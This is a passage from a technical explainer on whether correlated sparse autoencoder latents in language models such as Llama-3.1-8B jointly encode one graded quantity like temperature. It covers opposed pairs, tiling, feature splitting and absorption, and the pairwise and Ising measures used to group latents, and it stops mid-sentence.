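# Whether correlated sparse autoencoder latents together form one continuous, interpretable direction

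## What does it mean for many latents to form one direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rebuild another network's internal activity from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained models compute, use SAEs to break that activity into parts small enough to label. They usually read each latent as a separate concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic text.

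This practice works poorly for quantities such as temperature, age and calendar year, which vary by degree. An SAE often has several latents that respond to different amounts of the same quantity. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature range, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. The two latents could represent unrelated concepts or parts of a single scale along which the model represents temperature.

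### Activation vectors and the autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, the activation vector x, for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each token is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning because a model's neurons tend to encode many concepts at once, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains. An SAE describes the same point as a sum of a few vectors from a much larger set.

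Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with shorter symbols:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

To compute z, the encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation, takes the inner product of the result with each row of the matrix E (one row per latent), and adds an offset c. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting latent values measure how strongly each latent is active on this token. The decoder turns z into the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. If only latents 7 and 19 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, then x̂ is twice column 7 plus half of column 19, plus b.

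Training has to reward sparsity as well as accuracy, and the older method puts both into one loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ drives more latent values to zero. Because the penalty grows with the size of each value, it also shrinks the values that stay above zero, which makes it harder to read amounts from them. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. A typical k is 64 out of 32,768 latents. A small value on a long decoder direction gives the same result as a large value on a short one, so *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, fixes every decoder direction at length one. The latent value alone then gives the magnitude.

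Latent values in these SAEs are never negative. ReLU guarantees this. TopK alone would allow negative values, but Gao and colleagues add a ReLU in their code and see no change in training, because the k largest values are almost always positive. A single latent can therefore represent movement away from zero in only one direction, so an axis with two opposite ends needs two latents.

Requiring latents to be non-negative is a design choice. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the common variants ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all correspond to sparsity penalties with a non-negativity condition. Their alternative keeps the k values of largest magnitude, whatever their sign, and yields a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". They also report better reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the same change worsened reconstruction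 on real language and vision models, although the learned dictionaries were more stable. The difference may be due to training details. Either way, if the architecture prevents one latent from covering both ends of a scale, finding a separate latent at each end is weak evidence for two concepts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The decoder formula assumes that activations are sums of meaningful vectors. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. Under this hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A direction is a straight line, and an activation's position along it represents the amount of a feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn. An input about the mountain produces an activation far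 along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". Every activation has a position along each of thousands of such directions.

According to Goodfire, the field's early hope was that each decoder direction would match one of the model's own directions. Each latent would then represent one concept, and its value would be the concept's intensity. Peng and colleagues use a narrower standard. They consider a latent interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, so a latent can meet their standard and still measure intensity poorly.

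Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are straight directions) from a weak one (some are). Circular representations of weekdays and months are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a feature that isn't a straight direction is not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim should name one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. The claim should also specify whether a linear formula can read the feature from the activation, or whether the model uses the feature to produce its output.

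The result can depend on which feature the researcher tests. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A group of latents could similarly look disordered if the researcher ranked the inputs by a quantity slightly different from the one the model represents.

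"Linear" also has two meanings here. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. A curved feature can satisfy the second claim. Each point on the curve then has its own ray from the origin, whose angle gives the meaning, and distance along the ray gives the intensity. For temperature, the vector's length would measure how strongly temperature is present, and its angle would give the number of degrees. An increasing latent value might track either the length or the angle.

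### Four readings of a correlated group

Suppose several latents fire together, or one after another, on texts about temperature. A researcher can combine them into a group coordinate, a single number meant to represent an input's position on the temperature scale. The coordinate is monotonic if it never reverses as the temperature rises. It is continuous if intermediate temperatures get intermediate positions and small changes in temperature produce small changes in position. Whether to expect either property depends on what kind of group the latents form.

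The latents may stand for separate concepts that co-occur. For example, "beach", "sunscreen" and "heatwave" turn up in the same texts but aren't different amounts of one quantity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) warn that raw co-activation doesn't distinguish this case from the one where latents jointly represent a single object, because both produce correlations.

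The group may instead describe one straight direction or one curved path. Bhalla and colleagues list temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines in Llama-3.1-8B, days of the week as a circle, and years as a helix. Such a curve is a simple case of a manifold, which is a curve or surface on which a concept's representations lie. Olah treats intermediate cases as a sign that a representation is continuous. For example, if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days are more than a set of labels that occur together.

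Lastly, the latents may be redundant copies. Decoder directions with a cosine similarity near 1, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction, suggest this but do not establish it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) expect similarities close to 1 whenever many latents are packed closely together on one low-dimensional manifold, even though those latents cover different parts of it. True copies must also respond to the same amounts.

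The predictions differ on four points. The last is about interventions, in which a researcher changes the activation while the model runs and records how its output changes.

| Reading | Order | Intermediate values | Shape | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts that co-occur | No order required; any order reflects which texts mention what | Mixtures of concepts, with no special place for "halfway" | No single path; decoder directions need not be related | Raising one latent brings out its own concept |
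| One straight direction | Monotonic along the line | Points between the ends, on the same line | One dimension holds all the positions | Adding one fixed vector raises the amount from any starting point |
| One curved path | Ordered along the path, but a straight projection may reverse | Points on the curve between neighbours | One number gives the position, several dimensions hold the curve | A fixed vector soon leaves the path; the push has to turn with it |
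| Redundant copies | Each latent gives the same order as the whole group | Only those that a single latent already has | Nearly parallel decoder directions | Raising any copy has much the same effect |

No single column is enough to show that a group of latents forms one direction. Co-occurring concepts can fall into a plausible order by accident, for instance if "snow", "jacket" and "sunscreen" happen to follow temperature. A line and a gentle curve give the same ranking. A group that ranks every input correctly may still have no influence on the output, which is why the intervention column matters. Real groups can also be mixtures, as in the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, where latents covered local stretches of a manifold and were also partly redundant.

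### Three ways to code an amount

How the latents share out an amount is a separate matter from the shape of the underlying path. A latent's tuning curve, its value plotted against the quantity, shows the arrangement. Over five levels of some quantity, idealised latent values might run like this:

| Code | Latent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing value | A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
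| Successive thresholds | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiling | F | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | G | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Latent A is the textbook case, where a single latent's value is already the coordinate. Latents B to E switch on at successive thresholds and stay on. Each one alone separates only values below its threshold from values above it, but their sum increases from 0 to 4. Because these latents switch on abruptly, the sum takes only whole-number values.

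Latents F to H tile the quantity, which means that each responds to one part of the range. Latent G rises and then falls, so a test for monotonic latents would reject it. The plain sum of F, G and H equals 1 at every level, so it can't distinguish the levels. The weighted sum 1 × F + 3 × G + 5 × H recovers their order, giving exactly 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A researcher who only inspects latents one at a time, or adds them without weights, would miss this scale.

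Tiling occurs in trained SAEs. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and each latent fired on its own arc. When Bhalla and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents calendar years, they found some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that encode the decade. The visual cortex has the same arrangement, with different cells responding to edges at different angles.

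The decoder directions determine the shape of the path. If B, C, D and E all share one decoder direction, each new latent moves the reconstruction further along a straight line. Their decoder directions make these latents look like copies, but their tuning curves differ. If their decoder directions differ, the path bends at each threshold. With F, G and H, the path is straight only if the point for level 3 lies on the line between the points for levels 1 and 5. Otherwise the path has a corner at level 3, and the SAE approximates a curve with straight segments.

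### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using latents. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) describe it in *Principal component analysis*, the procedure starts with a table that has one row per input and one column per entry of the activation vector. Each column is centred by subtracting its mean, and a covariance matrix S is computed to record how every pair of columns varies together. The first component is the unit-length vector a along which the inputs' positions have the greatest variance. It satisfies Sa = λa, so a is an eigenvector of S, and the number λ is the variance along it. Each later component maximises the remaining variance at right angles to the previous ones. Dividing a component's λ by the sum of all of them gives its share of the total variance. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example, nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, the first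 component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and reflects overall size, and the second accounts for 16.7% and reflects shape. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and the large teeth happen to be on the left of their plot. Positions along a component can be negative, unlike latent values, so a single component can run from cold through mild to hot, where a standard SAE needs at least two latents. But PCA selects only for variance, and the direction with the most variance may not be the quantity the researcher has in mind.

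## Why would an autoencoder split one quantity among several latents?

Suppose a model stores a temperature t as the vector tv, where v is a fixed direction. One latent can reconstruct this vector perfectly, or two with decoder directions v and −v if t can also be negative. More latents would not lower the L1 penalty, which is already as low as perfect reconstruction allows because the active latent's value equals the length of the vector. A group of five or ten latents for temperature therefore needs an explanation.

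### Opposed pairs

Opposed pairs are common among latents that fire very often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. For every pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder rows by that of the decoder directions, then scored each latent by its highest product with any other latent. Two exactly opposed latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Identical copies would also score 1, but they found none. They conclude that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line.

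These frequent latents could be a by-product of training. To check, the team removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had far fewer frequent latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the frequent latents seem to reflect structure in the model's activations.

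Some of the lines track a quantity. Positions along certain decoder directions correlate with a token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. The combined value of another opposed pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Other pairs have no fixed meaning. In one layer-12 pair, the two latents seemed to follow "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The team pushed activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. For the best-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2–5% of outputs unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. An opposed pair is good evidence of a line, but what the line's ends mean may change from text to text.

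### Three codes for one straight segment

An opposed pair is enough only if the line passes through the origin. Suppose only a small fraction of inputs mention a temperature, and their activations are x = (1, t), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. The 1 marks the mention, and t gives the amount. All other inputs have x = (0, 0). The temperature inputs then lie on a segment that misses the origin. The decoder's offset b can't supply the 1, because b is the same for every input.

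Here are three ways to encode the segment with decoder directions of length one:

- An offset latent points along (1, 0) and always has the value 1. An opposed pair along (0, 1) and (0, −1) adds the amount, with value |t|.
- Two end latents point at the ends of the segment, along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their values are (1 + t)/√2 and (1 − t)/√2. At t = 0.5 these are 1.06 and 0.35.
- Five tiles fan out at angles of −36°, −18°, 0°, 18° and 36°. Only the tile nearest to x is active, and its value is the length of x.

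| Code | Latents | Active at once | Mean L1 cost | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset latent and opposed pair | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Two end latents, blended | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Five tiles | 5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.22 |

The L1 term is the total distance travelled along the decoder directions. For an exact code, it is at least the length of x, which averages 1.15 here, because a straight line is the shortest route. The first two codes reach x by indirect routes, so their L1 terms are larger. The tiles' route is almost straight but ends slightly off x, with a mean squared error of about 0.011. If the loss includes an L1 penalty with weight λ above roughly 0.04, the tiles give a lower loss than the end latents. Ten tiles would halve the largest error with nearly the same L1 term, so the loss keeps falling as latents are added.

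In TopK SAEs, a small k has a similar effect, because the tiles use one of the k active latents and the exact codes use two.

An autoencoder can therefore encode a straight line as a tiling, so you can't infer the shape of the path from the number of latents in a group. A group coordinate can recover t exactly from the two end latents, as the difference of their values divided by their sum. With the tiles, the identity of the active latent gives t only to within the width of a tile.

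### How many latents a quantity attracts

An SAE that spends five latents on temperature has fewer left for everything else. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it. The best allocation puts each new latent where it lowers this sum most. For a feature that is either on or off, the first latent removes nearly all the loss and a second removes none. An SAE with N latents then covers the N most frequent features. For something like the segment, the loss falls gradually. The fifth latent for a common quantity may save more than the first latent for a rare concept.

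Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, latents pile up on the common manifolds, and the share that finds new features drops towards zero. In one simulation where only the most frequent feature had a gradually falling loss, an SAE with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

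Their experiments on single shapes show when this might happen. On the circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. Every point on these shapes was the same distance from the origin. When the team let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a feature in d dimensions, or one opposed pair per dimension. Olah reads a curved feature's length as its intensity and its angle as its meaning, which implies that the distance varies in real models. Michaud and colleagues also think it varies, and they say the plateau is probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

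They leave open which regime real SAEs are in. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how steeply firing frequencies fall in Gemma Scope SAEs, but by their own formula that slope should equal 1 + α, so the estimate is doubtful. Decoder directions give a more direct clue, because a fine tiling would leave many of them nearly parallel. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbours. The team checked the exceptions in one SAE and found that each one's nearest neighbour never fired in 250 million tokens. SAEs trained on an image model, Inception-v1, had many more near-parallel directions, though these may be redundant copies.

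### What the L1 penalty favours

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a lower bound on the number of latents. They consider a feature that occupies d dimensions (at least two) at a fixed distance t from the origin. If at most k latents may be active for it at once, with k less than d, then keeping the error below ε takes at least

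C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. With d = 2 and k = 1, halving the error doubles this minimum. With d = 3 and k = 1, it quadruples. Once k reaches d, a set of d perpendicular directions is enough, or d opposed pairs if latent values can't be negative. The dimension d counts the space that the feature spans from the origin. The straight segment above counts as two-dimensional because it misses the origin, so a feature can need several latents without being curved.

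This bound allows an SAE to use d latents at once, but Dalili and Mahdavi's second result is that the L1 penalty makes that solution unstable. The penalty shrinks every active value by the same amount, λ in their version of the loss. If the decoder's directions are the feature's d perpendicular axes, an input between the axes uses all d latents and loses λ on each, for a total error of λ√d. A single latent pointing at that input would lose only λ, so turning a spare latent towards the diagonal lowers the loss. The same argument applies to the remaining gaps until neighbouring directions are about λ/t apart in angle. Covering a d-dimensional sphere that finely takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1) latents.

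The proof assumes the best possible latent values for every input. A trained encoder only multiplies by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple cut-off, so it may be unable to produce those values. This limitation could stop the splitting, which might explain why the proof conflicts with the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found. Varying the distance from the origin shouldn't by itself stop the splitting, because the argument about shrinkage holds at any distance.

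### What the encoder can compute

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the region of activation space in which a latent fires. For a ReLU latent, this region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true for JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A TopK latent must also be among the k most active latents, so its regions are wedge-shaped and depend mainly on angle.

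A flat boundary that cuts off a 45° arc of a circle of radius 1 misses a concentric circle of radius 0.5 and cuts off about 125° of one of radius 2. A ReLU latent therefore can't represent a fixed range of angles if the distance from the origin varies a lot. This fits the plateau that Michaud and colleagues observed in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The wedges in a TopK SAE cover the same angles at every distance, so the plateau may not occur there.

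The straight segment x = (1, t) is even more restrictive, because the input to a latent's ReLU is a linear function of t. The latent's value can rise or fall with t, but it can't peak in the middle. Three tiles in the five-tile code fire only in the interior, so a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can't compute the code. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can, because it activates an interior tile whenever x points closest to that tile's direction.

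In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent that peaks at mild temperatures therefore suggests that the path bends, provided the rest of the activation doesn't change systematically with temperature. In a TopK SAE, the same peak could also occur if the path is straight.

Hindupur and colleagues tested their account on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, and at most about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In a second test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, because it activates the same number of latents, k, on every input. Their design, SpaDE, measures the distance from an input to a set of learned reference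 points. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, but could also divide a single cluster into smaller ones. None of these clusters contained a graded quantity, so the link to temperature or age is an inference.

An SAE can also split a quantity among more latents than necessary because k, the number of latents allowed to fire on each input, is too small or too large. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including line segments, circles and helices. In the ideal outcome, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans a shape and fires together on all of it. Capture was best near k = 4. With a smaller k, the SAE split shapes among latents that it also used for other shapes. With a larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point. They call this dilution and also report it for Llama-3.1-8B.

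### Feature splitting and absorption

Groups of related latents also arise for concepts that don't vary in amount. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation. A large SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. This is called feature splitting, and the resulting latents have no natural order. Five latents for kinds of weather may also be an unordered group produced by feature splitting.

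In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs that fit it because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, an SAE might have one latent for hot weather and another for heatwaves. If the heatwave latent's decoder direction already includes the "hot" direction, the SAE can reconstruct a text about a heatwave with one active latent instead of two. The hot-weather latent then switches off at the highest temperatures, so its tuning curve rises and falls like a tile's, even if the model itself has a single straight direction for heat. A well-chosen weighted sum of the two latents would still increase with temperature.

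How often absorption occurs depends heavily on the architecture. The standard benchmark uses the first letters of words, where a latent for "starts with A" should fire on every such word. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and found mean absorption scores of 0.11 for TopK, 0.27 for ReLU and 0.55 for JumpReLU. Their own design, which replaces each single decoder direction with a block of directions that switch on together, scored 0.05. First letters are yes-or-no features, so the rates for graded quantities may differ.

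### Do larger autoencoders undo the split?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting and tiling have a limit, so larger SAEs need not keep breaking quantities into smaller pieces. They assume that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of "atomic" directions, using at most K at a time in non-negative amounts. They prove that this set is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller set that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K directions on some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom can still recover the common ones, as long as its k suits the data.

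On this view, a large enough SAE stops splitting the quantity. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for them learns a blend of all three. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately. The segment has a similar structure. Its offset latent corresponds to "pet" and the opposed pair to "dog" and "cat", so each end latent is the sum of the offset and one member of the pair.

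Peng and colleagues found this splitting for words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the test words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, because a new latent covered them. At 131,072 latents, one latent again fired on at least 93% of each group. The drop on "ab" words disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest, which suggests that too small a k had caused most of the splitting.

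Their main test counts how many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger SAE, up to one with 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Two latents match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 or, in a separate test, if their values have a correlation of at least 0.7.

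| Smaller SAE and type of match | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 latents, k = 32, decoder directions | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 4,096 latents, k = 128, decoder directions | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 4,096 latents, k = 32, latent values | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| 32,768 latents, k = 64, decoder directions | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The main figure of about 70% therefore depends on the SAEs' size and sparsity. Random variation in training also limits it. Two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents that differed only in their random seed shared 54.5% of their directions. More frequent latents were more likely to persist in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

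A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45°, which is lenient for tiles. In the five-tile code, an outermost tile and the middle tile are 36° apart and would count as a match. A quantity with a coarse tiling in a small SAE and a fine one in a large SAE could therefore pass the test on directions. The test on latent values is harder to pass, because a narrow tile is inactive over much of a broad tile's range.

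Another result from Peng and colleagues suggests that fine tilings are rare in these SAEs. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of texts and found that pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. For PCA, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. They then counted only matches in which neither latent had a second candidate above 0.7. A fine tiling would produce many second candidates, but the SAE figures fell only slightly, to 25–57%.

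These findings conflict less with the theory of Dalili and Mahdavi than they seem to, because Peng and colleagues used TopK, which has no L1 penalty, and raised k along with the number of latents. The lower bound on latents also disappears once k is large enough for the feature's dimension. The two sides still disagree about what the basic units are. The uniqueness proof requires every combination of K atoms to occur on some input, and pieces of one scale break that condition, because a single temperature can't be both freezing and hot. A further theorem allows mutually exclusive children if they share a parent. For temperature, this would mean one latent that fires on every temperature and others for particular ranges.

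Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on activations inside language models. Their persistence counts don't separate graded quantities from yes-or-no topics, so even with a persistence rate of 70% across all latents, a few quantities could still be split among more latents each time the SAE grows.

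## How are the latents that belong together found?

An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore compute a similarity score for each pair, link the pairs that score highly, and treat each cluster of linked latents as a candidate group. The resulting groups depend on the score and on the inputs used to compute it.

### Correlation depends on which inputs count

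The two end latents that encode the segment x = (1, t) show the problem. On inputs that mention a temperature, one value rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so their Pearson correlation (the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations) is −1. On every other input, both values are 0. Across a whole corpus, the two latents are mostly inactive together and active together, which raises the correlation. If a fraction p of inputs mention a temperature and t is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation is

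r = (2 − 3p)/(4 − 3p)

The correlation between the two latents is +0.50 when 1% of inputs mention a temperature, 0 when two-thirds do, and −1 when all do. It can be positive because both latents concern temperature, and negative because they respond most to opposite ends of the range.

In the five-tile code, no two tiles ever fire together, so a search for positive correlations misses the group. Negative correlations are also hard to detect across all tokens. If 1% of tokens mention a temperature, each tile fires on about 0.2% of tokens, and two unrelated latents that rare would fire together about four times in a million tokens. Seeing zero coincidences instead of four is weak evidence that the tiles are related. Among the 10,000 tokens that mention a temperature, each tile fires on about a fifth, so independent latents would fire together about 400 times, and zero coincidences would clearly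 show a negative correlation.

Which latents are grouped together also depends on the length of text used to count co-occurrence. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) counted two latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2b as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. This way, tiles for cold and mild weather can co-occur, because a text may mention a cold morning and a mild afternoon, but so can any two latents that fit the text's subject. When the paper divided the latents into three clusters, the clusters corresponded to types of document: code and mathematics, short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

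### Pairwise measures

In the table below, N is the number of inputs, nᵢ is the number on which latent i fires, and nᵢⱼ is the number on which both i and j fire. The last three columns show each measure for the segment's three codes when 1% of inputs have a temperature.

| Measure | Definition | Two end latents | Opposed pair | Neighbouring tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between decoder directions | 0 | −1 | 0.95 |
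| Pearson correlation, all inputs | Covariance over product of standard deviations | +0.50 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| Pearson correlation, temperature inputs | As above | −1 | −0.60 | −0.20 to −0.26 |
| Jaccard overlap | nᵢⱼ/(nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional co-activation | nᵢⱼ/nᵢ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | ln(N·nᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ)) | 4.6 | −∞ | −∞ |

Decoder cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used to cluster latents, needs no data. It finds tiles and redundant copies, but it gives the end latents a score of 0, as if they were unrelated. It can also miss related latents in trained dictionaries. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025), latents for the same concept tended to fire together, yet their average cosine similarity was −0.056, slightly below the 0.000 for latents of different concepts. The training method always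 allowed latents for one concept to fire together, which favours perpendicular directions.

Latents with similar directions need not fire together. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared latents in SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found a median correlation of at most 0.03 between the values of a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. Both tiling and feature splitting would produce this pattern.

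*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups latents whose decoder directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, even if those directions are not close to each other. This method can group perpendicular latents, but only if the group has more latents than the subspace has dimensions, because any two directions lie in a common plane.

Pearson correlation over a broad corpus finds the end latents, but its values are close to 0 for opposed pairs and tiles. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) linked latents of a driving model if their on/off patterns correlated above 0.35, which produced four clusters of 27 to 64 latents. In the 50 scenes that activated one cluster most strongly, the mean speed was 1.04 standard deviations below average, and for another cluster it was 0.98 above. The method found speed without using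 speed labels, but it put slow and fast driving into separate clusters.

Jaccard overlap, which Clarke and colleagues used for their clusters, is high for redundant copies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats values above 0.5 as a sign of possible redundancy. But the end latents have an overlap of 1, and neither is redundant. The overlap is low whenever one latent fires much less often than the other. If a heatwave latent fires on a tenth of a hot-weather latent's inputs and nowhere else, their overlap is 0.1.

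Conditional co-activation, the probability that latent j fires given that latent i does, handles this case better. It is 1 for hot weather given heatwaves and 0.1 for heatwaves given hot weather. Its weakness is that a latent that is always active scores 1 given any other latent.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would if they were independent, so an always-active latent scores 0 with any other latent. But PMI exaggerates coincidences between rare latents. Two latents that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, score 13.8, three times as much as the end latents.

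### Ising couplings

All of these measures can confuse direct links with indirect ones. If latents for "sunscreen" and "surfboard" both tend to fire with a latent for "beach", they will correlate with each other even if nothing else connects them. To remove such links, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists fit to the firing of neurons. Each latent has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

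p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ sets how readily latent i fires by itself, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly i and j favour the same state. Of all distributions with the observed firing rates and pairwise correlations, this one has the highest entropy, as *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) explains. It therefore assumes no structure beyond them.

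The formula implies that, once the states of all other latents are known, the log-odds that latent i fires are

2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

Switching latent j on therefore adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log-odds that latent i is active, if all other latents stay fixed. A latent that is always active gets a large field and small couplings. In the beach example, the state of "beach" already accounts for the correlation between "sunscreen" and "surfboard", so their coupling is 0. Tiles get negative couplings because they exclude each other. If some other latent fires on every temperature text, conditioning on it in effect limits the comparison between tiles to those texts, where their exclusion is easy to detect.

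An Ising model can account for a common cause only if one of the latents represents it. Suppose two latents have no direct coupling, but each has a coupling of 1 to a topic that has a field of 0 and that no latent represents. Leaving the topic out of the model gives the two latents a coupling of ½ ln(cosh 2), or about 0.66. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* notes a similar effect in recordings, where an unobserved neuron induces three-way interactions among the observed ones. Ising couplings therefore reduce the shared-topic problem but don't eliminate it.

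The guarantee that a zero coupling means no direct link also requires every pattern of states to be possible. A TopK SAE violates this condition because exactly k latents fire on each input, and tiles that never fire together violate it too.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold present in the input. They define a manifold that spans d dimensions as captured when one fixed set of at most d latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. They count shattering and dilution as two forms of tiling. In shattering, different latents fire on different regions of the manifold, with almost no overlap. In dilution, the sets of latents that fire at different points overlap heavily, but no set of about d latents accounts for the whole manifold.

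The average sign of the couplings within a group helps to distinguish the regimes, given a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

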